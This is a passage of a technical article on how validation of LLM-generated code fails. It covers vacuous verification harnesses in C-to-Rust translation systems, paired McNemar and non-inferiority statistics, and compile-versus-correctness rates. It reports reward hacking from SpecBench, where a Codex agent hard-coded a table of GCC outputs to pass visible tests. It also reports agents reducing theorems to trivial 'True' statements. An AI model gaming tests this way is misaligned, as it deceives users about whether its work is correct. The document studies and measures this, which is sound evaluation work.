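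In three other cases, the check ran an input that exposed the error but examined only part of the result. SACTOR accepted a poker program in which a stub returns "true" for every card. The test printed a failure message but returned the exit code for success, and the check read only the exit code. RustMap's check on a compression program passed the output through a recovery tool before decompressing it, which hid the damage. One of C2SaferRust's tests ran a utility that was losing data, but checked only its exit status and error message.

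Checks generally worked when they compared complete outputs on inputs that exposed a defect. The inputs recorded by ACTOR's check exposed defects only in translations that the check had rejected. FLOURINE's fuzzer rejected all the defective files that Hassnain found in FLOURINE's release, but the release still included them.

### Four bytes that became a sum

FLOURINE is the subject of Eniser (2024), in *Towards Translating Real World Code with LLMs*, which describes its output as validated Rust translations. One of the released files translates a C function that packs four bytes into a 32-bit number:

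```c
return o1 | (o2 << 8) | (o3 << 16) | (o4 << 24);
```

The `<<` operator shifts a number's bits to the left, so each byte lands in its own quarter of the result. The Rust version, with its lines condensed, is:

```rust
(o1 as u32)
    .wrapping_add(o2.wrapping_shl(8) as u32)
    .wrapping_add(o3.wrapping_shl(16) as u32)
    .wrapping_add(o4.wrapping_shl(24) as u32)
```

Here the Rust wrongly shifts each byte before widening it to a larger integer, whereas the C widens it first. Rust's `wrapping_shl` divides the shift distance by the number of bits in the value and uses the remainder. A byte has 8 bits, so shifts of 8, 16 and 24 all become shifts of 0, and the function adds the four bytes together. For the bytes 24, 211, 56 and 46, the C returns 775,475,992 and the Rust returns 337.

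The types are all valid, so the code compiles. Almost any test would reveal the error, because the two functions agree only when the last three bytes are all zero. In C, the function also has undefined behaviour whenever the fourth byte is 128 or more, because the shift then overflows a signed integer. A careful tester would discard that half of the inputs, but nearly all the rest would still reveal the error.

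FLOURINE's fuzzer caught this error, and the system's log records the file as not equivalent to the C, yet the release includes it among the successes. Hassnain found the same mismatch between log and release in 20 of the 286 files, six of which were defective. In each of those six, the release contains the model's first attempt instead of the later one that the fuzzer accepted.

### A proof that never reached its assertion

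In a more ambitious check, *VERT* (Yang, Takashima and colleagues, 2024) first produces a reference copy of the program in Rust. A compiler turns the original into WebAssembly, a low-level format designed for web browsers, and a rule-based tool turns that into Rust. The copy is almost unreadable, but it should behave like the original. A language model separately writes a readable translation, which VERT compares with the copy, first by random testing and then with a model checker called Kani.

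*Kani* (2026) explains how the tool works. It translates Rust into a form that CBMC, a model checker for C, can analyse, and a solver then searches for a violation of the program's assertions. In *bounded* model checking, the search covers every permitted input but only a limited number of loop repetitions. Kolyakov, Calvo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Harnesses, Default Checks, Limited Coverage*, express the search as a formula:

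*execution is possible* AND NOT *property holds*

If the solver finds an execution that satisfies the formula, it has found a bug. If no such execution exists, the property passes.

The VERT paper describes a harness that gives both functions the same input and asserts that their outputs are equal. In simplified form:

```rust
let n = any_input();
assert!(translation(n) == reference(n));
```

Hassnain found that the released harness did something different:

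```rust
let result = translation(12);
let n = zero_or_one();
assert!(result == reference(n)); // never reached
```

It runs the model's translation at the fixed value 12, then chooses either 0 or 1 as the input for the reference copy. Even if execution had reached the assertion, the assertion would have compared results for different inputs, and many correct translations would have failed. But execution never reached the assertion in any of the 90 passes that VERT recorded for bounded checking, so the solver found no violation and the translations passed. Of those 90 translations, 21 were defective, including the hexagonal-number function.

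The random testing was also weaker than it looked, because the released command only replays saved inputs and only 2 of the 506 benchmarks came with any. VERT's records don't show whether the researchers used this command or a more thorough one for their results. The paper reports that, with Claude 2, VERT raised the share of translations passing random tests from 31% to 54% and the share passing bounded checking from 1% to 42%. The bounded-checking result is hard to trust if the released harness produced it.

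When Hassnain ran the random tester properly for 30 seconds on each of 36 defective functions, it reported failures in 24 of them. Only six of those 24 showed a real difference on an input for which the C has defined behaviour. So even a working random tester would have missed most of these defects, and most of its failure reports would have been misleading without a filter for undefined behaviour.

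In formal verification, a check that passes because it never tests the condition of interest is called *vacuous*. According to *Bounded Loops* (2026), commercial model checkers now routinely look for vacuous passes. *Verify the Verifier* (2026), a paper on testing chip designs, shows one way to do this, in which the tool also checks whether the situation covered by each assertion can occur. A similar check on VERT's harness would have exposed the problem.

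Similar errors also occur in other verification projects. Kolyakov and colleagues studied 2,005 verification harnesses, most of them apparently written by people, from 24 C and Rust projects. In 35 of these harnesses, across ten projects, the stated property appeared to differ from the intended one.

AI agents can produce empty checks on a larger scale. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CompCert4Lean*, used agents to move a formally verified C compiler from one proof language to another. The first audit found that 1,091 theorem statements had become `True`, which is trivial to prove. Like stubs, they passed the build but proved nothing about the compiler. After repairs and further review, the new version gave the same results as the original on 37.4 million test inputs.

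### What the defect counts can support

The counts are not error rates. The nine defects that Hassnain's harness found in C2SaferRust are probably an undercount, because the harness caught only 20% of planted bugs. Many of those it missed were in code that the test inputs never ran. Dividing nine by 0.2 would not correct the figure, because planted bugs differ from real ones. Each planted bug changes one operator or constant, but in one real C2SaferRust defect, the translated `tail` utility saved a setting in the wrong variable, so a request for the last three bytes of a file returned the last three lines.

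The defect counts can't be used to rank the systems either. Hassnain found defects in 2% of FLOURINE's translations and 24% of ACTOR's, but 185 of the 286 FLOURINE functions only read or set one field of a data structure. ACTOR's translations included whole programs, and about half of their defects concerned how they read numbers. For example, Rust's standard parser rejects " 12" because of the space, while the usual C functions accept it. How much this difference matters depends on the application. The sample is also limited to the translations that researchers released. They released PtrTrans's Rust code for only one of 16 projects and did not release the translations behind SACTOR's main results.

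Some of these systems used outdated models, such as Claude 2 and GPT-4o, and newer models would probably make fewer of these mistakes. But a better model would not fix the faults in the checks, such as assertions that can never be reached.

The audit is strong evidence that behavioural checks can fail unnoticed, and that a reported success rate needs evidence about the check behind it. It is much weaker evidence about the effects of optimising for compilation. Most of these systems tested behaviour as well as compilation, and Hassnain did not compare any of them with a version that had no compiler feedback. A model may have introduced some of the defects while fixing compile errors, but it could equally have made them on its first attempt. Distinguishing the two would require running the same translator on the same programs with and without the feedback, and comparing the results program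 by program.

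## Paired tests for a hidden regression, worked through on one study

Zhou and colleagues ran nearly this comparison. They used Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, to translate the same 300 C programs into Rust with two procedures. The baseline was a repair loop. The new method, decoding-time verification, added compiler checks while the model was still writing. Both procedures could generate the same maximum amount of text. The C programs were accepted solutions to programming-contest problems, with a median length of 46 lines.

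The compiler alone steered both procedures. In the differential tests afterwards, a translation counted as correct if it matched the C program on every test input:

| | Baseline | New method |
|---|---|---|
| Compile | 217 (72.3%) | 246 (82.0%) |
| Correct | 28 (9.3%) | 25 (8.3%) |
| Compile but wrong | 189 (63.0%) | 221 (73.7%) |

The baseline also receives the compiler's messages, so the experiment measures the effect of optimising harder for compilation, not the effect of using compiler feedback at all. With a single attempt and no feedback, only 49 of the 300 translations compiled.

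### McNemar's test

One could compare 28 correct programs with 25 as if they came from two separate samples, but that would waste information. Both procedures faced the same programs, and a program that is easy for one is usually easy for the other. A paired test compares the results program by program:

| | New method correct | New method not correct |
|---|---|---|
| **Baseline correct** | 17 | 11 |
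| **Baseline not correct** | 8 | 264 |

Zhou and colleagues report the 11 and the 8, and the other two counts can be calculated from the totals. "Not correct" includes translations that do not compile.

McNemar's test (1947) uses only the 19 *discordant pairs*, the programs on which exactly one procedure succeeded. The other 281 programs add the same amount to both totals, so they cannot show which procedure is better. If the two are equally good, each discordant pair is as likely to favour one as the other. The *p*-value is the probability that 19 fair coin tosses split at least as unevenly as 11 to 8.

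There are 2¹⁹ = 524,288 possible sequences of 19 tosses, and 169,766 of them contain eight heads or fewer. The probability of such a result is 0.324. Doubling it to include equally uneven splits in the other direction gives

*p* = 2 × 169,766 / 524,288 = 0.648

Two equally good procedures would therefore produce a split this uneven about 65% of the time, so the loss of three correct programs could easily be chance. For compilation, the gain is clear. Of the 71 discordant pairs, the new method alone succeeded on 50 and the baseline alone on 21 (*p* < 0.001).

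Other versions of the test lead to the same conclusion. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) found in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* that the exact test above is too conservative. When there is no difference, it is meant to report one 5% of the time, but across 9,595 scenarios with up to 100 pairs it did so about 2% of the time on average. It therefore also misses more real differences. They recommend subtracting the probability of the observed split from the *p*-value, which lowers it here to 0.50.

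Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, use a one-sided version of the test to check whether a language model has deteriorated after engineers make it cheaper to run. This version counts only splits against the new model, so it gives 0.324 here.

It also helps to report the size of the imbalance. In *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*, Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues (2026) do this with an odds ratio, dividing one discordant count by the other. For the translations, the ratio is 11/8, or about 1.4, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.5 to 3.9, so losses could be anywhere from half as common as gains to almost four times as common.

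The test can detect a regression with even fewer discordant pairs if they are lopsided enough. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.7 solved 106 of 116 programming problems. After Codex GPT-5.5 reviewed and revised its answers without running them, only 96 were correct. The review fixed 3 wrong programs and broke 13 correct ones. Those 16 discordant pairs gave a *p* of 0.021.

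### What the data leave open

Zhou and colleagues conclude in their main text that there is "no evidence of eroded behavioral correctness". In the appendix they go further and say that the paired analyses "rule out a hidden behavioral regression". Only the first conclusion is fair, because a high *p*-value can mean either that two procedures are equally good or that the experiment was too small to tell them apart.

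A confidence interval for the difference is more informative. With 8 gains and 11 losses among 300 programs:

difference = (8 − 11) / 300 = −1.0 percentage points

standard error = √(19 − 3²/300) / 300 = 1.45 points

95% interval = −1.0 ± 1.96 × 1.45, or about −3.8 to +1.8 points

The data are compatible with anything from a gain of about 5 correct programs per 300 to a loss of 11 or 12. The baseline produced only 28, so the largest of these losses would be about two fifths. The interval is approximate because there are so few discordant pairs, but a similar calculation on the ratio of the two success rates still allows a loss of about 35%. Losses this large are still possible, so the data don't support the claim to have ruled out a regression.

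Zhou and colleagues also compared the average share of tests that each translation passed, scoring translations that did not compile as zero. The average was 23.9% for the baseline and 22.4% for the new method, a difference of −1.5 points. They estimated the uncertainty in this difference with a *paired bootstrap*, which repeatedly resamples the programs. Each round draws 300 programs at random from the original 300, so that some appear several times and others not at all, and keeps each program's two scores together when calculating the difference in averages. After thousands of rounds, the middle 95% of the differences form the interval, which ran from −5.2 to +2.3 points.

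This measure uses more of the data because it counts a translation's drop from passing 90% of its tests to passing 40%. But its interval still includes a loss of more than a fifth of the baseline's average. Partial credit can also give a bad program too high a score. For example, a stub that always prints "No" passes every test whose answer is "No". The new method's average was slightly lower than the baseline's, even though the measure gave it an advantage, since translations that newly compile had scored zero before and could not score lower.

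In the same paper, Zhou and colleagues interpret a similarly uncertain result more generously when it favours their method. They removed one component at a time and tested each version on 100 programs. The full method got 10 right, and the reduced versions got 8, 5 and 8. They call this a lead in the main text, although the *p*-values ranged from 0.18 to 0.75. In an appendix caption, they caution that 100 programs can reliably reveal only differences of about 10 points or more, and that smaller non-significant differences should not be read as zero. The same caution applies to the comparison on 300 programs, although a sample of that size can reveal somewhat smaller differences.

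This mistake is common in other fields. *Evaluating rural health outcomes*, a paper on medical statistics, cites a review of 88 studies from the 1990s that investigated whether treatments were equivalent or concluded that they were. In 67% of them, the researchers claimed equivalence because an ordinary test found no significant difference.

### How many programs a test would need

The *power* of a test is the probability that it detects a real difference of a given size. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, sets out the standard formula for paired results. Slightly simplified, the number of programs required is

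*N* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × *d* / *δ*²

where *d* is the share of discordant pairs and *δ* is the difference to detect. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% false-alarm rate and the 0.84 to 80% power. In this experiment *d* is 19/300, or 6.3%. Detecting a drop of 2 points would take

*N* = 7.85 × 0.0633 / 0.02² ≈ 1,240 programs

A drop of 2 points matters here because it means losing 6 of the baseline's 28 correct programs. With 300 programs, the chance of detecting it was below 30%. The smallest drop detectable with 80% power at that sample size is about 4.1 points, or 12 of the 28.

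The value of *δ* should be the smallest loss that would matter, not the loss observed in the experiment. Kotawala warns against judging a result by its power at the observed difference, because that calculation only restates the *p*-value.

Pairing already makes the experiment much more efficient. With the same success rates, two separate samples would each have needed about 2.5 times as many programs to reach the same precision. Kotawala found a median factor of 2.15 across 40 comparisons of language models on a public leaderboard.

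The main obstacle is the low success rate. Only 36 of the 300 programs had a correct translation from either procedure, so the other 264 contributed nothing to the test. Kübler and colleagues, by contrast, had about 20,000 questions for a model that answered 57% of them correctly. About 4% of the results changed, which gave them over 800 discordant pairs, enough to detect a drop of 0.3 points.

They recommend dropping questions whose results are unlikely to change. To find these, they ran the original model ten times on a benchmark of about 12,000 questions, with some randomness in its answers, and removed the questions it always or never got right. This nearly halved the benchmark but kept 86–89% of the discordant pairs. The equivalent for code translation would be to choose programs that the model gets right some but not all of the time. The loss measured on those programs would overstate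 the loss across all programs.

The definition of success may add to the problem. A translation fails if it differs from the C program on even one input, and a fuzzer generated many of those inputs. Suppose both translations of a program mishandle the same malformed line of text. Both count as failures, so if the new one also gives wrong answers on ordinary inputs, the count of correct programs does not change. The average share of tests passed would fall, which is a good reason to report both measures.

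### Showing that a loss is small

An ordinary test measures the evidence against the assumption that two methods are equally good. A *non-inferiority test* instead measures the evidence against the assumption that the new method is worse by at least some *margin*. The researcher calculates a confidence interval for the difference and checks whether its lower end rules out a loss that large. The usual choice is a 90% interval, which leaves a 5% chance of error at that end. An *equivalence test* also uses the upper end to rule out a large gain.

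For the translations, the 90% interval runs from about −3.4 to +1.4 points, so the verdict depends entirely on the margin:

| Margin | Share of the baseline's correct programs | Non-inferior? | Programs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 11% | not shown | 3,920 |
| 2 points | 21% | not shown | 980 |
| 3 points | 32% | not shown | 435 |
| 4 points | 43% | yes | 245 |

The last column uses a formula from *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026). It has the same form as Kotawala's but replaces 1.96 with 1.64, because only one end of the interval matters. It gives the number of programs needed for 80% power when the two methods are in fact equally good. Singh applies the formula to equivalence tests, but those tests must pass at both ends, so their power at these sample sizes would be only about 60%.

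The margin has to be fixed in advance. Otherwise, somebody who had already seen these results could pick a margin of 4 points and declare the new method non-inferior, even though that margin would allow a loss of more than two fifths of the correct programs. Axelsson (2025), in *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions*, suggests asking how large a disadvantage would be acceptable given the new treatment's benefits. Decoding-time verification generated about a quarter less text per program than the baseline. A user might accept a small loss of correct programs in return, but probably not a loss of a third.

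Axelsson also describes a common medical guideline that the margin should be at most half of the smallest benefit the standard treatment plausibly has over a placebo. If the "placebo" is a generator that gets nothing right, the baseline's smallest plausible benefit is about 6.5 points, so the margin could be at most 3.3. The new method would narrowly fail even this lenient test.

A margin that is reasonable for one benchmark can be too wide for another. *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles in English and Korean, uses a margin of 10 points to decide whether models do equally well in both languages. For four models, McNemar's test found a significant difference, but it was under 5 points and so within the margin. The same margin would be useless for the translations, because the baseline's success rate is only 9.3% and even a generator that never wrote a correct program would be within 10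 points of it.

*Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (Patodiya, 2026) gives a more informative null result. It compared two compressed models, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, on 542 Python tasks. The smaller model solved 48 tasks that the larger one did not, and the larger solved 45 that the smaller did not (*p* = 0.836). The 90% interval excluded a deficit of more than 2.4 percentage points for the smaller model. Both models solved about 67% of the tasks, so that is less than 4% of the larger model's successes. Patodiya acknowledges setting the margin at 3 points after seeing the data. This weakens the formal test, but the interval is still informative because it doesn't depend on the margin.

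Few researchers fix a margin. Singh examined 16 claims that a compressed language model was equivalent to the original, taken from research papers, model descriptions and software documentation. None stated a numerical margin in advance.

### Where the correct programs came from

Zhou and colleagues report conditional correctness of 13.0% for the baseline and 10.2% for the new method. This drop is larger than the one from 9.3% to 8.3%, but the 13.0% and 10.2% describe different sets of programs. The new method's figure includes programs that the baseline could not compile. Those programs are probably harder, which alone could lower conditional correctness.

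The reported figures allow a more useful breakdown:

| Programs that compile under | Number | Correct from baseline | Correct from new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both procedures | 195 | 24 | 21 |
| The baseline only | 21 | 4 | – |
| The new method only | 50 | – | 4 |
| Neither | 33 | – | – |

These add up to 299, because the behavioural results seem to leave out one program that compiled under both procedures.

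The new method compiled 50 programs that the baseline did not, and the baseline compiled 21 that the new method did not, a net gain of 29 for the new method. Only 4 programs in each group were correct, so these differences produced no net gain in correct programs. The counts do not show whether the other 46 newly compiling programs were stubs or serious attempts that went wrong.

Of the 11 programs that only the baseline got right, 4 did not compile under the new method, so a user would notice the failure. The other 7 were hidden losses, because they compiled but gave wrong results.

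Zhou and colleagues compared only the 195 programs that compiled under both procedures, so that the harder programs that only the new method compiled would not lower its score. Of these, 10.8% were correct with the new method and 12.3% with the baseline. The discordant pairs were 7 programs that were correct only with the baseline and 4 that were correct only with the new method (*p* = 0.549). The average share of tests passed was 3.2 points lower with the new method, with an interval for the change from −7.5 to +1.1.

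However, this restriction introduces a selection effect of its own, because whether a translation compiles depends partly on the procedure. Suppose that, for a hard program, the baseline's translation compiles only 20% of the time, when the model happens to interpret the task correctly, and half of those translations are correct. The new method's translation always compiles and is correct 10% of the time, so both procedures succeed 10% of the time. But among the runs where both translations compile, the baseline is correct 50% of the time and the new method 10%, so the restricted comparison would show a large regression where none exists.

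The restriction can also hide a real regression. If a method got difficult programs to compile by replacing them with stubs, many of those stubs would be among the 50 programs that the restriction leaves out.

Medical researchers face the same choice. Axelsson distinguishes *intention-to-treat* analysis, which includes every participant in the group they were assigned to, from *per-protocol* analysis, which includes only those who completed the treatment as planned. Per-protocol analysis shows how well the treatment worked for people who received it, but the people who complete one treatment may differ from those who complete another. The comparison on all 300 programs is like an intention-to-treat analysis and should carry the most weight, with the comparison on 195 programs as a useful supplement.

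The paired data firmly support the conclusion that the new method produces more translations that compile but are wrong. This happened with only the new method for 53 programs and with only the baseline for 21 (McNemar's test, *p* < 0.001). Most of the 53 had failed to compile with the baseline, so the increase isn't a loss of correct programs. But a user who checks only whether the code compiles would have accepted 32 more wrong translations from the new method.

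### Results with other models

Zhou and colleagues repeated the behavioural comparison with Gemma-4-E4B, a small model from Google, on 200 of the programs. Each procedure produced 30 correct translations. But the compile rate fell with this model, from 93.5% to 86.0%, so the result cannot show whether a rising compile rate hides a loss of correctness. It does show that conditional correctness can rise, here from 16.2% to 17.6%, even when the new method solves no more programs than the old one.

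On the same 200 programs, Qwen3-4B's correct translations fell from 23 to 19 (*p* = 0.424). These programs are part of the original 300, so this result is not additional evidence of a regression. On the remaining 100, correct translations rose from 5 to 6.

The most useful comparison would have been with Qwen3-30B-A3B, the strongest of the three models. Its compile rate rose from 92% to 97% on 100 programs, but Zhou and colleagues do not report how many of its translations were correct. A stronger model would probably have solved more of the programs, giving a paired test more correct translations to compare.

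### Repeated runs and repeated tests

Qwen3-4B generated its output partly at random, and each procedure ran only once on each program, so some of the 19 discordant pairs may not be caused by the difference between the procedures. Kübler and colleagues ran the same model twice with the randomness switched off, and 1.3% of its results still changed because of rounding errors. Changing the hardware or software raised this to as much as 2.8%. On 300 programs, those rates would produce 4 to 8 discordant pairs, and randomness in the output would normally add more.

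McNemar's test remains valid despite this noise, because random changes are equally likely in both directions, but individual losses are hard to interpret. The new method failed on 11 of the 28 programs (39%) that the baseline got right, but a second run of the baseline would have failed on some of those 28 too. Running the baseline twice would show how many.

The problem is smaller when a procedure edits existing code, because the earlier version is available for comparison. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (Vaccarino, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) studied models that turn written problems into formal specifications for a solver. Like a compiler, the solver gives no error messages once a specification runs, even if the specification describes the wrong problem. When a language model criticised and rewrote the specifications, it broke 11.8% of those that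 had been correct. A procedure that used fixed checks, and kept a rewrite only if those checks found fewer faults in it, broke 1.3%.

Running each procedure several times per program and averaging the results would reduce the noise. If all 19 discordant pairs were due to random word choice, ten runs would cut the standard error from 1.45 points to about 0.46. If they came from lasting differences in which programs each procedure can translate, extra runs would barely reduce the error, and the study would need more programs instead. In either case, the analysis has to average the runs for each program before comparing programs, because ten runs on 300 programs are not 3,000 independent pairs.

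Another problem is that running many tests makes a false alarm more likely. Zhou and colleagues report seven McNemar tests of correctness across their models and variants. If none of the differences were real and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm at the 5% level would be up to 30%. Researchers therefore often require stronger evidence from each test. Patodiya corrected for all 276 possible pairs among 24 models because she had chosen which pairs to discuss after seeing the results. Xiang and colleagues' regression only just remained significant after a correction for multiple tests, with *p* rising from 0.021 to 0.046.

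Such corrections protect against reporting a difference that isn't there, but they also make real regressions harder to detect, so they don't support a claim that a method is safe. With a simple correction for seven tests, detecting a 2-point drop in the translation experiment would take nearly 2,000 programs instead of 1,240. Naming one main comparison in advance avoids most of this increase.

When a benchmark covers several kinds of task, Kübler and colleagues suggest three tests. The first pools the discordant pairs from every task and works best if the damage is widespread. The second examines the task with the largest drop, correcting for having selected that task, and works best if the damage is confined to one task. The third is a compromise, Fisher's method, which combines the *p*-values from the separate tasks and is reasonably sensitive to both kinds of damage.

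## Compile and correctness rates side by side, in benchmarks and in practice

Few researchers compare two procedures program by program, as Zhou and colleagues did, but many more report a compile rate and a correctness rate for one set of outputs. The table below lists such pairs of rates from work published in 2026. The first four works cover several versions of a system, and each of their rows gives the rates for the most heavily optimised version.

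Two of the works cover tasks of a different kind. In *Can Coding Agents Implement Missed Compiler Optimizations?*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked four coding agents to add optimisations to LLVM, which rustc and many C compilers use to produce machine code. Vaccarino and colleagues had models write formal specifications for solvers. A specification has no compile rate, so the table instead gives the share that ran and produced a result. The specification figures cover the models' first attempts, before any repair.

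| Work | Task and model | Compile or run | Correct | Correct among those that compile or run | Behavioural check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | C to Rust, 300 programs, Qwen3-4B | 82.0% | 8.3% | 10% | Same output as the C on every test input |
| Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues | Rust translation and new programs, 50 tasks, seven models | 86.9% | 63.0% | 73% | Tests |
| *HELIOS* | Decompilation, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 94.9% | 53.2% | 56% | Tests |
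| Li and colleagues | 400 failed C and C++ builds, Qwen3-Coder-30B | 89.8% | 53.0% | 59% | A second model compares each patch with the developer's |
| Xu and colleagues | 228 LLVM patches, four agents | 99.6% | 58.3% | 59% | Proof tool and speed estimate on generated programs |
| Vaccarino and colleagues | 5,020 logic specifications, two Claude models | 97.4% | 78.3% | 80% | Final answer |
| Vaccarino and colleagues | 346 constraint specifications, same models | 61.3% | 36.4% | 59% | Final answer |
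| Vaccarino and colleagues | 600 planning specifications, same models | 100% | 68.8% | 69% | Equivalence to a reference |

These figures measure how far a compile rate overstates correctness. They don't measure the harm done by optimising for compilation, because the gap between the two rates can grow while a generator improves, as it did with compiler feedback in Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues' experiments. The gap can also shrink without any improvement, as it did when Zhou and colleagues' method lowered a second model's compile rate and left its number of correct programs unchanged.

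The rows can't be used to rank the generators either, because the correctness tests weren't equally strict. A logic problem has only three possible answers (true, false or uncertain), so a flawed specification can easily give the right one, whereas Zhou and colleagues' translations had to match the C program on every test input.

### Which outputs to count

The rate of hidden errors depends on the denominator. Vaccarino and colleagues counted 1,495 wrong specifications among 5,966, and 1,230 of the wrong ones (82%) ran without an error. Of all 5,701 specifications that ran, 22% were wrong.

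The two percentages can even rank the same kinds of problem in opposite orders:

| Kind of problem | Share of wrong outputs that ran | Share of running outputs that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 957 of 1,088 (88%) | 957 of 4,889 (20%) |
| Constraint | 86 of 220 (39%) | 86 of 212 (41%) |
| Planning | 187 of 187 (100%) | 187 of 600 (31%) |
| All | 1,230 of 1,495 (82%) | 1,230 of 5,701 (22%) |

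Among specifications that run, those for constraint problems, such as scheduling and resource allocation, are more likely to be wrong than those for the other two kinds of problem. Constraint problems look safest in the middle column because most of their failures produce an error message.

The middle column shows designers of repair loops how many failures the loop cannot detect. When Vaccarino and colleagues repaired only the specifications that failed to run, accuracy rose by 10.7 points on constraint problems but did not improve on logic or planning problems. The right-hand column is for users deciding whether to trust a specification that runs.

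Logic problems supplied 84% of the 5,020 outputs, so the totals mostly describe those problems. The outputs came from only 702 problems, because two models each attempted every problem three or five times.

Warnings about possible errors need to be interpreted with the same care. On the logic problems, a model reviewing its own specifications flagged every wrong one, but also 90.6% of the correct ones. About 23% of the specifications it flagged were wrong, compared with 22% of all specifications, so a warning barely changed the chance that a specification was wrong. Vaccarino and colleagues' fixed checks flagged 95.3% of the wrong specifications and 42.6% of the correct ones. By the same calculation, about 38% of the specifications they flagged were wrong.

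Comparing several attempts would have found few of these errors. On the harder of the two sets of logic problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was wrong about 23% of the time, but three independent attempts disagreed on only 7 of the 500 problems because the model usually made the same mistake each time.

Some of the planning failures were caused by errors in the benchmark, Planetarium, which generates its problem descriptions from templates. One template put a robot's name where its position belonged, producing sentences such as "The robot is at tile robot1." It also reversed the direction between neighbouring tiles. The models translated this text faithfully and failed all 58 affected problems, which accounts for 116 of the 187 wrong planning outputs. Excluding those problems lowers the share of wrong outputs among the planning specifications that ran from 31% to 15%. After Vaccarino and colleagues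 corrected the text, Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 52 of the 58 problems and Sonnet solved 49. Like the wrong specifications the benchmark was testing, the faulty descriptions caused no error anywhere in the pipeline.

### Four success rates for the same patches

The LLVM experiment shows how much a correctness rate depends on the test. Xu and colleagues took 19 small optimisations that LLVM's developers had recently added, one of which replaces a shift and a truncation with a single comparison. They gave each agent the code from just before each optimisation was added. Each agent attempted every task three times, and 227 of the 228 patches built.

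Xu and colleagues then generated up to 1,000 small test programs per task by altering LLVM's own tests, for example by changing a constant to a boundary value. They ran the patched compiler on each program. They used a tool called Alive2 to try to prove that the optimised program still behaved like the original, and another tool to estimate whether it would run more slowly. A patch was valid only if it passed both checks on every program, and 133 of the 228 patches (58%) did.

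The results look very different when test programs are counted instead of patches. In a similar comparison, between 97.0% and 98.5% of the optimised programs were valid, depending on the agent, compared with 98.4% for the human developers' patches. But a compiler processes enormous numbers of programs, so a patch that mishandles one in fifty is a bad patch. None of the human patches' 288 failures changed what a program does, and all but one were slowdowns. Three of the four agents, however, wrote patches that changed a program's behaviour, on between 4 and 7 of the 19 tasks.

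Validity is also lenient in that a patch that does nothing passes. The agents' most common mistake was to handle only the example in the request and miss related cases. When Xu and colleagues also required a patch to do at least as well as the human one on every test program, the agents' success rates fell to 19–28%.

Between 18% and 28% of the patches passed LLVM's own tests. Some of the others failed because these tests compare the compiler's output with an expected text, and so reject some correct optimisations. In one such case, the agents' version was better than the developers', and LLVM accepted a change that Xu and colleagues proposed based on it.

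### When the target is a test suite

A test suite is a much stronger target than a compiler because it checks some of what a program does. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured what agents do with such a target. Its 30 tasks range from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The agent receives a written specification, starter code and visible tests, which it can run as often as its budget allows. The researchers then run a second set of tests that the agent has never seen.

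Each visible test covers one feature. The held-out tests combine features that the specification already requires. For a database, the visible tests might check joining, grouping and filtering separately, and a held-out test would use all three in one query. Zhao and colleagues define the *reward hacking gap* as

gap = share of visible tests passed − share of held-out tests passed

In most settings, the agents passed nearly all the visible tests but a much lower share of the held-out ones. For Claude Code with Opus 4.6, the gap between the two pass rates was between 43 and 48 points under each of three search strategies. Weaker models tended to have larger gaps, although their visible scores were almost as high. Gaps were also larger on larger tasks, reaching at most 21 points where the reference solution had under 10,000 lines and up to 100 points where it had over 25,000.

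The most extreme example came from Codex on a task to write a C compiler. The agent ran the visible test programs through GCC, an existing compiler, and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. Its "compiler" looked up each input in the table and produced a program that printed the stored answer. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the run, the agent had written a real compiler, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search procedure kept whichever version had the higher visible score, so it discarded the real compiler.

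Deliberate exploits of this kind were rare. More often, agents wrote separate code for each feature, and the pieces did not work together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out tests, because its grouping code could not find columns that a join had created.

"Reward hacking" is too strong a name for much of what the gap measures. Combining features is harder than using them one at a time, so an imperfect program that doesn't game the tests would also have a gap. If a program handled each feature correctly 95% of the time, independently of the others, it would pass 95% of tests that use one feature but only 77% of tests that use five. A program that fails every test has a gap of zero, so a zero gap doesn't always mean that a program works well.

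Giving the agents better visible tests had mixed results. When Zhao and colleagues added tests that combined features, the gap on a database task fell from 35 points to 9, but that task has only 11 held-out tests, so each one accounts for about 9 points. The gap grew by 25 points on the C compiler and barely changed on several other tasks. The remaining gap was often large.

Careful human supervision may have narrowed the gap between visible and held-out test results, but it didn't remove it. Zhao and colleagues also tested Claude's C Compiler, which Opus 4.6 wrote under human direction and which passes a suite of over 900 programs used to test GCC. It passed 97.8% of SpecBench's visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones, a gap of 14.5 points. Autonomous agents on the same task had a median gap of 55 points. The comparison favours Claude's C Compiler, because about half of the held-out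 tests came from the suite that had guided its development.

Nearly all its failures were cases where it accepted invalid programs. For example, it compiled a call that passed three arguments to a function with two parameters. The GCC suite contains only valid programs, so nothing during development had penalised this. A code generator trained to satisfy this compiler would have had an even weaker check on its correctness than usual.

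An earlier study by the same group comes closer to measuring the effect of optimisation, because it compares each result with the starting code. Agents tried to speed up 43 kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors. The agents could measure a kernel's speed in isolation, while the researchers separately measured how fast a whole model trained with the kernel. In 73.8% of cases, the kernel became faster in isolation but training did not speed up. The gap between the success rates on the two measures grew from 26.4 points after 10 steps to 57.8 points after 100. This is good evidence that further optimisation increasingly improved only the kernel's speed in isolation. It is weaker evidence of harm, because the 73.8% includes cases in which training speed stayed the same.

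### Meta's tests for submitted changes

Benchmarks have a reference solution or a hidden test suite to reveal errors. Companies that change working software usually have neither, but they do have the previous version. *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes using that version to look for regressions when an engineer submits a change.

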